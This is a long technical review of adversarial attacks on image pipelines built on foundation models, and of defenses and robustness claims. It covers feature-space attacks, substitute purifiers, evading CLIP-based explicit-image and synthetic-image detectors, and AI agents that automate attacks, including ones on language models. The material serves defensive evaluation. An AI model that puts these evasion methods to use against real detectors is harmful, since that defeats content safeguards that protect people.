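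This attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy under majority voting to 2.73 and 3.13 percent with two CIFAR-10 classifiers, and to 0.00 percent with three ImageNet classifiers. It limits LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on a neural network's features, to 0.05, but has no L-infinity or L2 budget. The results therefore don't contradict a claim of robustness at ε = 8/255, but they show that such robustness may offer little protection against an attacker who only needs the image to look unchanged.

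The TARO paper presents its method as a counterexample to the idea that diffusion models cannot support a robust purifier. In its version of the low-frequency test, DiffPure's accuracy was 0.0 percent and TARO-2-AA's was 90.10 percent. The test used 64 images in each of three trials, 100 attack steps and 20 random runs per gradient, whereas Kassis and colleagues had used 128 runs on CIFAR-10.

The contrast with DiffPure is too large to be a sampling effect. But 90.10 percent is only about 2.5 points below TARO-2-AA's usual clean accuracy, so the attack had almost no effect. The purifier may be robust to smooth changes, or the attack's gradient may have been poor. A tester could help distinguish the two by raising the LPIPS limit, as in the large-budget check described earlier.

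## How much real attackers know, and attacks that use only the public foundation model

The attacks in the previous sections mostly assume the attacker has the weights of every stage. Few attackers start with all of them, and security researchers disagree about whether a test should provide them. In many pipelines of the form C(F(A(x))), anyone can download the foundation model F, but the builder keeps the autoencoder A and the classifier C private.

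### Reasons to assume full knowledge

Kerckhoffs's principle, the 1883 rule that only the key should need to be secret, is a good reason to assume that the attacker knows the type of autoencoder and how the builder trained it. The principle alone doesn't justify assuming that the attacker knows every weight, because the autoencoder's private weights could serve as the key. But the attack on MagNet showed that keeping those weights secret gives little protection if an attacker can train similar autoencoders.

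A test close to the worst case also covers less informed attackers, so the tester doesn't have to guess which secrets will leak. Weights can leak through a stolen server, a former employee or a device that runs the model locally.

In practice, some attackers also have the weights. Gmail's malware-scanning pipeline uses Magika, a neural network that identifies an attachment's file type so that Gmail can send it to the right specialized scanner. Google had published the weights that Gmail was using. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) used those weights to make Magika misidentify malware files, and succeeded 90 percent of the time by changing only 13 bytes.

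A byte can't change by a small fraction, so they used the gradient to shortlist promising replacements, ran Magika on a random selection of them, and kept the best. With Gmail's permission, they also showed that a file altered this way could get past the whole detection system.

### Reasons to doubt it

The best-known objection is the title of a 2023 paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that this team from industry and academia could not identify any real attacker who had used gradients to craft an attack.

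Nasr and colleagues agree that such cases are very rare. They write that the usual explanation is that gradients are seldom the easiest way to reach the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to fool an image classifier can adjust the brightness or contrast, or try random variations until one works. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) similarly questions whether the standard threat model fits real deployments, where attackers have other methods.

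The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful attacker has no reason to report the method and the victim sees only a misclassified file.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders can access. They compared the answers with the assumptions behind six kinds of attack, including adversarial examples. They found that all six were possible in practice but concluded that research is often "too generous" to the attacker. Outsiders generally either could query a model and see its outputs or had no access at all. Even black-box attacks often assumed more queries than real systems would allow.

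The sample came from social media, online communities and personal contacts, so it may not represent the industry. Grosse and colleagues caution that attackers may have more opportunities than their questions about public access could reveal. One reason is that a company can truthfully answer that no outsider has access to its model even if most of that model is a public encoder that anyone can download.

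In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) study neural networks that detect malicious network traffic. They call white-box access to such systems "highly unrealistic" because outsiders can't even query them. They still give the attacker full knowledge in their tests, reasoning that a design that withstands these attacks should do even better in practice.

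They trained about 2,200 versions of a traffic classifier and attacked them with FGSM, PGD and a close relative of PGD. Networks with fewer layers, fewer input features and ReLU activations were harder to fool. But their argument for assuming a fully informed attacker holds only if the attacks came close to the worst case. All three attacks follow the gradient, so a network with uninformative gradients would also have scored well, even if other attacks could fool it. An attack that needs only the network's outputs would have tested for this.

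The two sides partly address different questions. Surveys and incident reports help estimate how likely an attack is, while a white-box test measures what happens if a capable attacker tries. A builder deciding how much to spend on defense needs both. Neither settles the intermediate case, in which the attacker has the foundation model, the largest stage, but not the autoencoder or the classifier.

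### Attacking the features

An attacker who has F but not C can't compute the classification loss. A feature-space attack replaces that loss with the distance d between the features of the clean and altered images:

maximize d(F(x + δ), F(x)) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker needs no labels or classifier. The distance has its lowest possible value, zero, at the clean image. The gradient there is therefore not useful, so the attacker should start from a random point inside the budget.

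The choice of distance matters because moving the features a larger Euclidean distance doesn't always push the classifier toward a wrong answer. Suppose the features, after subtracting their average over many images, are z = (2, 1), and a linear classifier is correct when its score, z₁ + z₂, is positive. Moving the features to (6, 3) covers a distance of about 4.5 and raises the score from 3 to 9, which makes the classifier more certain of the right answer. Moving them to (−1, −0.5) covers only about 3.4 but lowers the score to −1.5, which makes the classifier's answer wrong.

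Cosine similarity distinguishes these cases because it depends only on the directions of the two vectors. It is 1 for the first attack and −1 for the second. In a linear classifier, the correct class's score exceeds another class's by w·z + b, where w and b are the differences between the two classes' weights and biases. If an attack turns z into −cz for some positive c, this lead becomes −c(w·z) + b. When b is small, the lead changes sign whatever w is, so the attacker doesn't need to know w.

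Pulfer and colleagues used this approach in their 2025 study of vision foundation models. They subtracted the average features, then ran 50 steps of PGD to minimize the cosine similarity. The table shows the results for a small version of DINOv2 with two separately trained heads, one that classifies images and one that divides them into labeled regions. The segmentation score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.

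| Attack | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Gradient through the classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Gradient through the segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 |
| Feature-space attack on the patch features | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Feature-space attack on the summary feature | 7.9 | 19.2 |

Keeping the head secret protected these systems very little. The attack on the patch features used neither head, yet it did almost as much damage to each task as the attack designed for that task. When CLIP classified ImageNet-style photographs from text descriptions alone, the same method lowered its accuracy from 55.95 to 0.03 percent.

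None of the models, private or public, had a purifier in front of it. Pulfer and colleagues mention that resizing or flipping an image can disrupt their attack. An autoencoder might disrupt it too, unless the attacker computes the gradient through a similar autoencoder.

They also tested what happens when a builder retrains the public model and keeps the new weights private. LoRA is a form of retraining that uses less compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Under an attack computed on the public version of DINOv2, accuracy on a ten-class test was 0.2 percent with the frozen model, 10.4 percent after LoRA and 92.4 percent after full retraining on ImageNet. The other two models showed the same pattern. Full retraining changes the model enough that most of these attacks fail, though an attacker who obtained the new weights could compute a new attack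 on them.

### Detectors of synthetic images

The plain feature-space attack works less well when the classifier has to detect something subtle. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors that separate photographs from AI-generated images. Each used a frozen public encoder and a small private head, with no purifier. An attack that only pushed the features away from their starting point fooled the CLIP detector on 50 percent of the images it had classified correctly. A photograph's features can move a long way and still resemble those of a photograph.

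To find a better direction, Musso and colleagues trained a substitute head. It has one linear layer for image features and another for CLIP's encoding of two sentences, one stating that the image is real and one that it is fake. Training pulls each image toward the correct sentence and away from the wrong one. PGD then maximizes

‖v − t_true‖ − ‖v − t_false‖,

where v is the image's vector after the new layer, t_true is the vector for the correct sentence and t_false is the one for the wrong sentence. The attack used 14 steps and ε = 8/255.

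| Attack | CLIP (%) | Swin (%) | DINOv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | 50 | 51 | 28 |
| Features after one trained linear layer | 83 | 84 | 49 |
| Substitute head with the two sentences | 100 | 99 | 56 |
| Full white-box PGD | 100 | 100 | 62 |

The figures are the attacker's success rates. Training any extra layer gives most of the gain. The obvious comparison with an ordinary substitute classifier attacked with cross-entropy is missing, so it is unclear how much the two sentences help.

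DINOv2's apparent resistance is also doubtful. Musso and colleagues attribute it to a smoother feature space, but their attack may have used too few steps (14). Even their full white-box PGD succeeded only 62 percent of the time, whereas Pulfer's team reduced a DINOv2 classifier to 0.0 percent accuracy, although the tasks and heads were different.

The attacker needs more than the title suggests. In the tests above, the attacker trained the substitute head on the real detector's training images, with the same random alterations. When the attacker knew neither the images nor the alterations, the success rate against the CLIP detector fell from 100 to 70 percent. The number of images mattered much less. With only 100 real and 100 fake images from the detector's training set, the attack still succeeded 98.5 percent of the time.

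### One pattern for every image

An attacker can also compute a single pattern in advance and add it to any image. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvEncoder, the attack later used to test ZePAD. AdvEncoder trains a generator to produce one pattern that moves many images' features away from their original positions and changes the images' fine texture. The attacker knows the public encoder but not its training data or the final task.

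Zhou and colleagues tested an attack on encoders trained with 14 different methods, all with the same small network design. At ε = 10/255, the attack's average success rate ranged from about 61 to 88 percent, depending on the encoder. A visible patch covering 3 percent of the image succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on average against most encoders. Adding random noise to the input barely weakened the attack. The researchers did not test an autoencoder or any other learned purifier.

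They also found that the attack still worked after the encoder was fully retrained, which seems to contradict the 92.4 percent accuracy that DINOv2 kept. The results probably differ because they retrained on little data, which changes the weights less. Their larger budget and different encoders may also have contributed.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, applied the idea to models that examine microscope images of tissue. They used 900 images to train a pattern on the model UNI2-h by minimizing the cosine similarity between the features of clean and altered images. Training took about 13 minutes on one consumer GPU. They also hid random parts of the pattern and blocked some gradients inside the model during training, which weakened the attack on UNI2-h but helped it work on other models.

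Each model had its own linear classifier for nine kinds of tissue, with no purifier in front. The pattern reduced accuracy with UNI2-h to 12.27 percent, barely above the 11 percent expected from guessing. It also reduced accuracy with Virchow2 from 97.23 to 25.52 percent and with Prov-GigaPath from 96.42 to 48.69 percent, although the attack had not used either model. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

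A pattern optimized for one image is stronger than a universal pattern but doesn't transfer to other images. When Wang and colleagues optimized a separate change for each image, using the classifier as well, accuracy on those images fell to 0.00 percent, but the same changes left accuracy on new images at 95.00 percent. The universal pattern reduced accuracy by almost the same amount on new images as on the images used to create it.

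They conclude that even proprietary diagnostic systems are at risk. The evidence is indirect, since all seven models they attacked were public and five came from two developers. The budget was also large, at 20 brightness levels. On images from a different collection, the pattern lowered accuracy by only about 20 percent. A private diagnostic system might also use a different encoder or combine many tissue images before answering, and they tested neither case.

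### When the purifier is private

None of the four attacks above had to get through a private autoencoder. An attacker who expects one can train or download m substitutes A₁ to A_m and look for a change that works through all of them:

maximize (1/m) Σⱼ d(F(Aⱼ(x + δ)), F(Aⱼ(x)))

This attack combines the feature-space attack with the method Carlini and Wagner used against MagNet. Its success depends on how closely the substitutes' weaknesses match those of the real autoencoder.

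In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026; a different team from the pathology group) measured this similarity for purifiers. They placed each of eight purifiers in front of the same ImageNet classifier. The attacker knew the classifier but not the purifier, and couldn't query the complete system. The attacker ran 40 PGD steps through one substitute purifier, DDIM, which removes noise in only three large steps, and averaged each gradient over five random runs. The attacker then submitted the finished image to the other purifiers.

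The table compares this attack with two weaker ones at ε = 4/255. The figures are success rates for seven of the purifiers.

| Hidden purifier | No substitute purifier (%) | Averaging filter as substitute (%) | DDIM as substitute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 31.4 | 100.0 (same purifier) | 94.2 |
| JPEG | 19.4 | 35.8 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 7.4 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8 | 44.4 | 80.8 |
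| ContrastDiff | 5.0 | 8.8 | 58.0 |
| DCDefense | 6.0 | 9.8 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 6.2 | 13.2 | 91.2 |

Without a substitute, DiffPure looks almost perfectly secure. The attack succeeds 6.0 percent of the time, close to the 4.8 percent of images that the classifier got wrong after purification with no attack. With a good substitute, the attack succeeds more than ten times as often and takes about 2.3 minutes per image.

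The paper's average success rate of 80.4 percent includes the classifier with no purifier. For the eight purifiers alone, the average is 79.5 percent. Purification by itself caused errors on 2 to 13 percent of clean images, so it may account for part of this figure, rather than the attack.

To explain the transfer, Wang and colleagues added random noise to images and marked which pixel values in each purifier's output still depended on it. The marked areas overlapped for every pair of purifiers. Strong purifiers had fewer of these areas, which would explain why DDIM is a better substitute than an averaging filter. A change that gets through the filter may rely on pixels that a stronger purifier smooths away, but a change that survives DDIM has to use areas where most purifiers let changes through. The overlap fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because they did not build purifiers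 with less overlap and check whether transfer fell.

The result matters for defenses that pick one of several purifiers at random, because hiding the choice adds little protection if one altered image gets through most of them.

It is less clear how far the result extends to a private autoencoder in a three-stage pipeline. Purifiers that start from the same public diffusion model could share weaknesses for that reason alone, and an autoencoder trained from scratch on private data may share fewer weaknesses with the public ones. The classifier in the experiment was an ordinary network that the attacker knew completely. An attacker who also lacks the head would have to rely on the feature-space loss, which the experiment did not include.

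An attack that breaks one defense does not always work against others. Wang and colleagues found that PGD attacks transferred between four adversarially trained classifiers succeeded only 5.8 percent of the time on average. They also warn that large perturbations can exaggerate transfer, because they may damage an image enough to confuse almost any model. On ordinary classifiers, the best of seven transfer attacks succeeded 71.9 percent of the time with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 14.3 percent with a limit of 4/255. The pathology attack used 20/255, so its pattern might transfer much less at a smaller limit.

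### Making the public encoder robust

The main defense against feature-space attacks is to retrain the encoder so that attacks change its features less. One method, FARE, fine-tunes CLIP and similar foundation models with the adversarial training described earlier for tokenizers. Without using labels, it trains the new encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same features that the old encoder gave the clean one. TeCoA, an older method, uses labels to train CLIP to match attacked images with the text description of the correct class.

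An encoder whose features move little under attack can protect heads that its developer has never seen. If an attack moves the features by Δ, a linear head's lead for the correct class changes by w·Δ, whose size is at most ‖w‖·‖Δ‖. A correct answer therefore survives if its lead is larger than that bound, whatever the head's weights. FARE only limits the movement that its own training attack can find, so it gives no guarantee.

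In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) retrained several encoders on ImageNet with ε = 4/255. They then built a detector for sexually explicit images that gives a new image the label of the closest of 1,500 labeled examples. The attacker knew the encoder but not the stored examples. To disguise an explicit image, the attacker moved its features toward those of 16 harmless images, with ε = 8/255.

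| Encoder | Explicit images detected, no attack (%) | Explicit images detected under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 91.6 | 4.2 |
| CLIP retrained with TeCoA | 79.0 | 70.4 |
| CLIP retrained with FARE | 92.2 | 75.0 |

These figures count images in the detector's intermediate "uncertain" class as missed. Without that class, the FARE detector caught 98.4 percent of explicit images before the attack and 82.8 percent under it. It did worse against attacks meant to make harmless images look explicit, which reduced accuracy on those images from 92.2 to 56.4 percent.

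Croce and colleagues report that retraining lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet and on 13 other classification datasets. But it improved accuracy on a task where the encoder had to pick which of two images a person would find more similar to a third. With FARE, accuracy on this task rose from 87.2 to 90.6 percent without an attack, and from 0.0 to 74.3 percent under attack at 4/255. They also checked for gradient masking on this task and found that very large budgets reduced accuracy to zero, more steps made little difference, and an attack without gradients did no better.

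In the 2026 study of shared weaknesses, Wang and colleagues attacked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, after fitting it with each of four image encoders. At ε = 4/255, white-box attacks succeeded 35.0 percent of the time with ordinary CLIP and between 12.8 and 13.8 percent with the three robust encoders. Since the attack failed on most images even with ordinary CLIP, which has no defense, a stronger attack might raise all of these figures.

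Robust encoders also resist attacks computed on the ordinary public version. Attacks made on ordinary CLIP fooled the systems with robust encoders at most 0.6 percent of the time. But attacks made on FARE, a robust encoder, fooled a system using SimCLIP, another robust encoder, 11.6 percent of the time, almost as often as attacks made on SimCLIP itself (12.8 percent). A builder who privately retrains an encoder by a published method should therefore expect the attacker to start from a public encoder trained the same way.

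FARE limits how far the features move when the encoder's input changes by up to ε, but an autoencoder in front of the encoder may turn a change of ε in the original image into a larger change in the rebuilt one. The builder has to measure that larger change or run the training attack through the autoencoder as well.

### What secrecy buys

A secret can still make an attack slower, more expensive or less reliable. A tester can measure the effect by comparing an attacker who knows the secret with one who doesn't.

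Croce and colleagues made this comparison for the detector that the organization LAION used to remove explicit images from a large public dataset. The detector is a small head on top of a public CLIP encoder. Without an attack, it caught 99.6 percent of explicit images. At ε = 8/255, it caught none when the attacker knew everything and 28.2 percent when the attacker knew only the encoder. Hiding the head might help less against an attacker who trained a substitute head, which Musso's team did with as few as 200 labeled images in the easier of their settings.

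A rougher comparison gives no sign that keeping DiffPure secret would add much protection. With full access to DiffPure, Du and colleagues' attacks on ImageNet at 4/255 left 22 or 34 percent accuracy, depending on the classifier. The attack through DDIM, which had no access to the purifier, succeeded 63.6 percent of the time, leaving 36.4 percent accuracy. The gap is only approximate because the classifiers and test images may differ.

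Secrecy seems to have helped Gmail more. Nasr and colleagues developed a defense for Magika that relies on the defender keeping a small set of secrets. An attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time against the defended version, which is now in use. Before the defense, changing 13 bytes succeeded 90 percent of the time. They aimed to make Magika hard enough to fool that it is no longer the weakest part of the system, and don't claim to have solved the problem.

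The number of changed bytes is an imperfect measure of the attacker's effort. As they point out, a malware author can change a thousand bytes without anyone noticing, as long as the program still works. A 20 percent success rate is also more useful to an attacker who can try again. A better estimate of effort would count the labeled images, queries and computing time the attacker needs, and the number of attempts before the defender notices.

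Replacing a leaked autoencoder may delay an attacker, but how long depends on how quickly each side can start over. The builder should run the old adversarial images through the new autoencoder, because the attacker can reuse any that still work. If they all fail, the attacker has to compute new ones. For the pathology models, training a new universal pattern took 13 minutes, probably less time than most builders would need to train, test and install a new autoencoder.

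## What a reported robustness figure supports

Researchers usually measure robustness by attacking a system and counting the images it still classifies correctly. Let V again be the share of test images that a pipeline classifies correctly under every possible change within the budget. An attack tries only some of those changes, so accuracy under attack can't be lower than V. A certificate is a guarantee that no change below a given size alters the answer, and it limits V from the other side:

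certified accuracy ≤ V ≤ accuracy under any attack.

Certified accuracy counts only images that the pipeline classifies correctly and whose certificate covers the whole budget. A system can have certificates for nearly all its predictions and still be right only half the time, as happened with the FSQ tokenizer.

If certified accuracy is 30 percent and accuracy under the strongest attack tried is 55 percent, V lies somewhere between the two. These limits apply to the same V only if they refer to the same system, images, norm and budget. Most published defenses have no certificate, so their results show only that V is no higher than the reported figure.

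### Better attacks and more images

Running several attacks gives a tighter upper limit, especially if the tester combines the results image by image, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. Suppose one attack fools the pipeline on images 1 to 4 of ten, and another fools it on images 4 to 8. Accuracy is 60 percent under the first attack and 50 percent under the second, but the pipeline classifies only two images correctly under both, so V is at most 20 percent. With a random pipeline, the tester should rerun the finished adversarial images with fresh noise so that chance errors don't count as successful attacks.

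Test images are also only a sample of those the system will meet. If accuracy under attack is p on n randomly chosen images, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n ).

For p = 0.5, this is about 10 points with 100 images, 3 points with 1,000 and 1 point with 10,000.

Testing more images makes the figure for that attack more precise but doesn't bring it closer to V, and neither does calling the attack "white-box". The term means that the attackers knew every weight, regardless of how well they used that knowledge. It therefore applies both to the test that left DiffPure with 70.64 percent accuracy and to the one with exact gradients that left about 42 percent.

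### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It needs no tuning, which makes results from different papers easier to compare. The standard version runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the previous ones failed to fool:

- APGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss
- targeted APGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio
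- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random square-shaped changes, keeping those that help

The difference of logits ratio compares the score s_y of the correct class with the score s_t of a target class. If s₁, s₃ and s₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores, the attacker maximizes

−(s_y − s_t) / (s₁ − (s₃ + s₄)/2).

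Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 1,000, so the loss stays the same. With cross-entropy, the same multiplication can reduce the gradient to zero.

AutoAttack works best on a classifier that has useful gradients and always gives the same output for the same image. It uses whatever gradient the pipeline's code returns and can't replace a missing one, which is why CLIPure scored so well against it at first. For random pipelines, AutoAttack has a separate version that averages each gradient over 20 runs but leaves out FAB and Square Attack. Even ordinary PGD can do better than AutoAttack, as it did against one of the three-stage pipelines described earlier.

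Researchers sometimes use the name AutoAttack when they have run only some of its attacks. Liu and colleagues ran two forms of APGD in their tests of closed-loop prompting, the CLIP defense introduced earlier. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran only targeted APGD in *Backdoor as Probe*, a paper about another CLIP defense. Neither group's tests included Square Attack, which is a useful check for gradient masking.

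### Attacks designed for one defense

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that an attacker builds after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of the defense and limited only by the threat model. If the designers change the defense after a test, they need to test it with a new adaptive attack, because the old one targeted a different system.

An evaluation described as "adaptive" isn't necessarily a strong test. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defenses that had already been evaluated with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and that each defense needs its own careful analysis.

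Croce, Gowal and colleagues made a similar argument in 2022 about defenses that adjust the image or the model while the system is running. They examined nine of these test-time defenses and found that none was significantly more robust than an ordinary fixed model, and some made the underlying model weaker. A builder who adds such a step should also attack the system without it. If the best attack on each version leaves about the same accuracy, the extra step adds computation but no measurable protection.

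Language-model agents can now do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a defense's paper and code. The agent must then produce adversarial images, which a program scores. The benchmark includes 51 implementations from published research and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course.

In the later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the strongest combination of agents broke 37 percent of the research defenses and 87 percent of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30 and 79 percent. These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Some of the defenses already had published attacks, which could have been in the models' training data, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its success rate.

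Agents have also improved attack methods. *AI Agent Research*, a March 2026 blog post, describes Claudini, a project in which Claude Code repeatedly proposed, programmed and tested attacks on language models. The post reports that the project's best attack succeeded 100 percent of the time against Meta's SecAlign-70B, compared with 56 percent for the best existing method. These attacks don't target image pipelines, but the results suggest that Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion about automation no longer fully holds.

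Outsiders, whether people or agents, can only attack a defense they can run. *AutoAdvExBench* found 211 suitable papers with public code but could reproduce only 46, mostly because of outdated software or missing instructions. A defense may therefore have no published break because nobody could get it working.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing provides a lower limit on V. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. For an image x, g returns the class that f gives most often across many noisy copies x + η, where the entries of η are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

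Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. If f(x + η) is class A with probability at least p, and p is above ½, then g also returns A for every image within an L2 distance of

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

from x. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1.28 for p = 0.9 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is about 0.58.

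To prove this, they considered the worst classifier that would produce the same vote. When an attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ. Suppose that f returns A in some region containing a share p of the original cloud. The region that loses the most copies when the cloud moves is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary, with the boundary perpendicular to δ. That boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the move, the probability of A is therefore at least

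Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is less than r.

The proof uses only how often f returns class A and assumes nothing about gradients, so the classifier f can be the whole pipeline C(F(A(x))), including rounding, a codebook lookup or a long purifier. The guarantee holds against attackers who use gradients, queries or any other method.

In practice, the builder can't calculate p exactly and estimates it for each image:

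1. Run the pipeline on a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common answer as the candidate class A.
2. Run it on a much larger fresh set, such as 100,000 copies, and count how many times it returns A.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower confidence limit for p, often at 99.9 percent.
4. If this limit is above ½, return A with the radius r. Otherwise, decline to answer.

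At 99.9 percent confidence, the chance of wrongly certifying a given image is at most 0.1 percent. The number of copies also limits the radius r. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit for p is about 0.99993, so r can't exceed about 3.8σ.

### Adding a denoiser

Ordinary classifiers often misclassify noisy images, which makes p low and the radius small or zero. In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a denoiser in front of the classifier so that the classifier needs no retraining. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues later used a public diffusion model as the denoiser. They chose the diffusion step whose noise level matched σ and removed the noise in one pass. The certificate covers the denoiser and classifier together, so it holds without a proof that the denoiser removes adversarial changes.

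With 100,000 copies, each image requires 100,000 runs through the denoiser, foundation model and classifier. A purifier with 100 denoising steps would need ten million runs of its network per image. The builder must also use the vote in the deployed system, because the certificate doesn't apply to a pipeline that processes each image once.

The L2 guarantee can be small when converted to L-infinity. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, the largest possible L2 radius is about 0.95. If an attacker may change all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 color image, that radius covers a change of only about 0.6 brightness levels per value. The prediction may also hold under larger L-infinity changes, but this certificate doesn't prove it.

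Heavy noise also erases details that the later stages need. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss by placing a diffusion denoiser in front of DINOv2, with a separate head for each of four tasks. The table shows results on clean images with the largest version of DINOv2 they used. Higher is better except for depth error.

| Task | No denoising | Light noise, then denoising | Heavy noise, then denoising |
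|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy (%) | 97.51 | 98.03 | 83.49 |
| Segmentation score (%) | 76.94 | 77.04 | 63.24 |
| Depth error | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Image retrieval score (%) | 88.91 | 88.61 | 66.5 |

The largest loss was in depth error, which rose 57 percent, from 0.42 to 0.66. Classification declined least, so a builder who tests only classification could underestimate the loss in other uses of the same foundation model. These figures measure performance after denoising and are not certified accuracies.

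Belousov and colleagues also attacked the system with ε = 3/255. With light denoising, classification accuracy was 46.3 percent under a PGD attack that ignored the denoiser, but 2.2 percent under SIA, which randomly transforms the image at each step. With heavy denoising, performance was about 20 percent below its original level whether or not the images were attacked.

Belousov and colleagues ran some attacks using gradients through all three stages: the denoiser, DINOv2 and the task head. When they included heavy denoising at every step of the attack, the finished images did little harm. They suggest that the heavy noise destroys the adversarial change. Another possible explanation is that each step used only one random draw, which can make the gradient unreliable with so much noise. An attack that averages over many draws would help distinguish the two explanations.

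A certificate could not settle the question at this budget either. Under the diffusion model's usual noise schedule, the heavy setting corresponds to σ of roughly 1, so 100,000 copies could certify an L2 radius of at most about 3.8. Changing every value of the image by 3/255 gives an L2 distance of about 4.6, which is outside that radius.

### Three recent claims

When a defense has no certificate, a reader can ask which stages the attack differentiated through, whether the gradients were exact, how the test handled random values, and whether outsiders have attacked the system. The answers differ for three recent defenses, none of which has the full three-stage design. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) presents a purifier for an ordinary classifier. The other two defenses, closed-loop prompting and the test-time counterattacks from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*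 (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025), protect CLIP.

| Defense | Stages in the gradient | Exact gradient? | Random values | Attack by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PurSAMERE | Classifier only, with the identity in place of the purifier | No | Fixed and known to the attacker | None reported in the paper |
| Closed-loop prompting | All | Yes, for each random draw | Up to four draws per attack step | None reported in the paper |
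| Test-time counterattacks | CLIP only | Yes for CLIP, but the defense is missing | Attack ignores them | Yes, but through CLIP only |

#### PurSAMERE

PurSAMERE cleans a CIFAR-10 image by searching for a nearby image that a denoising model can reconstruct more accurately. It adds noise to a candidate image, uses the model to estimate that noise, and measures the error. It repeats this at 232 noise levels, adjusting the image each time to reduce the error. At each step, it takes the gradient at a neighboring image with a slightly higher error, which favors images whose neighbors also have low errors.

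Hoang and colleagues fix all the random values and reveal them to the attacker. The system then gives the same answer every time, so the tester doesn't have to average over runs or decide how to score them. In their main test at ε = 8/255, accuracy was 85.68 percent on clean images and 69.08 percent under 20 steps of PGD. With 200 steps on 1,000 images, it was 67.9 percent.

They call the result of this kind of test a "reliable lower bound" on accuracy under attack, because the attacker knows more than a real one probably would. But extra knowledge lowers the measured accuracy only if the attack uses it well. The result is still an upper limit on V.

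A better attack probably exists. Hoang and colleagues used the identity in place of the purifier's derivative, arguing that clipping and repeated optimization make the purifier hard to differentiate. But clipping has a derivative almost everywhere, and an attacker could use checkpointing to backpropagate through all 232 steps. Exact gradients were far more effective than the identity against the energy-based purifier that Du and colleagues retrained. PurSAMERE may be more robust, but an attack that uses the identity can't show that. The small difference between 20 and 200 attack steps suggests only that this attack would have gained little from more steps.

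The comparison with other purifiers may also be uneven. PurSAMERE's 69.08 percent appears beside a previous best of 39.16 percent from the 2024 study of diffusion purifiers by Liu, Liu and colleagues. That team used checkpointing in its attacks, so the older purifiers may have been attacked with more accurate gradients.

#### Closed-loop prompting

Closed-loop prompting uses text descriptions of the classes to adjust how CLIP encodes an image, then uses the image's features to adjust the descriptions. The system does this for 32 randomly altered copies of the image and gives more weight to copies whose features agree with the others.

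Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker can compute a complete gradient through these steps. The derivative exists except at the points where the system's selection of a copy's nearest neighbors jumps. The argument is sound for one fixed set of copies, but the system draws a new set each time, so the attacker also has to find a change that works for sets the attacker hasn't seen.

The table shows accuracy on two datasets, DTD (textures) and Caltech101 (objects), after training on 16 images per class. All three attacks used 100 PGD steps and ε = 1/255.

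| Attack | DTD (%) | Caltech101 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 57.57 | 92.01 |
| Adaptive test, one random draw per step | 22.93 | 68.64 |
| Adaptive test, four random draws per step | 19.28 | 60.37 |

Averaging accounts for only a small part of the drop, since one draw per step already reduced accuracy far below the main result. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they note that the adaptive test did not fix the random seed during the backward pass, so the main test may have handled the random copies differently.

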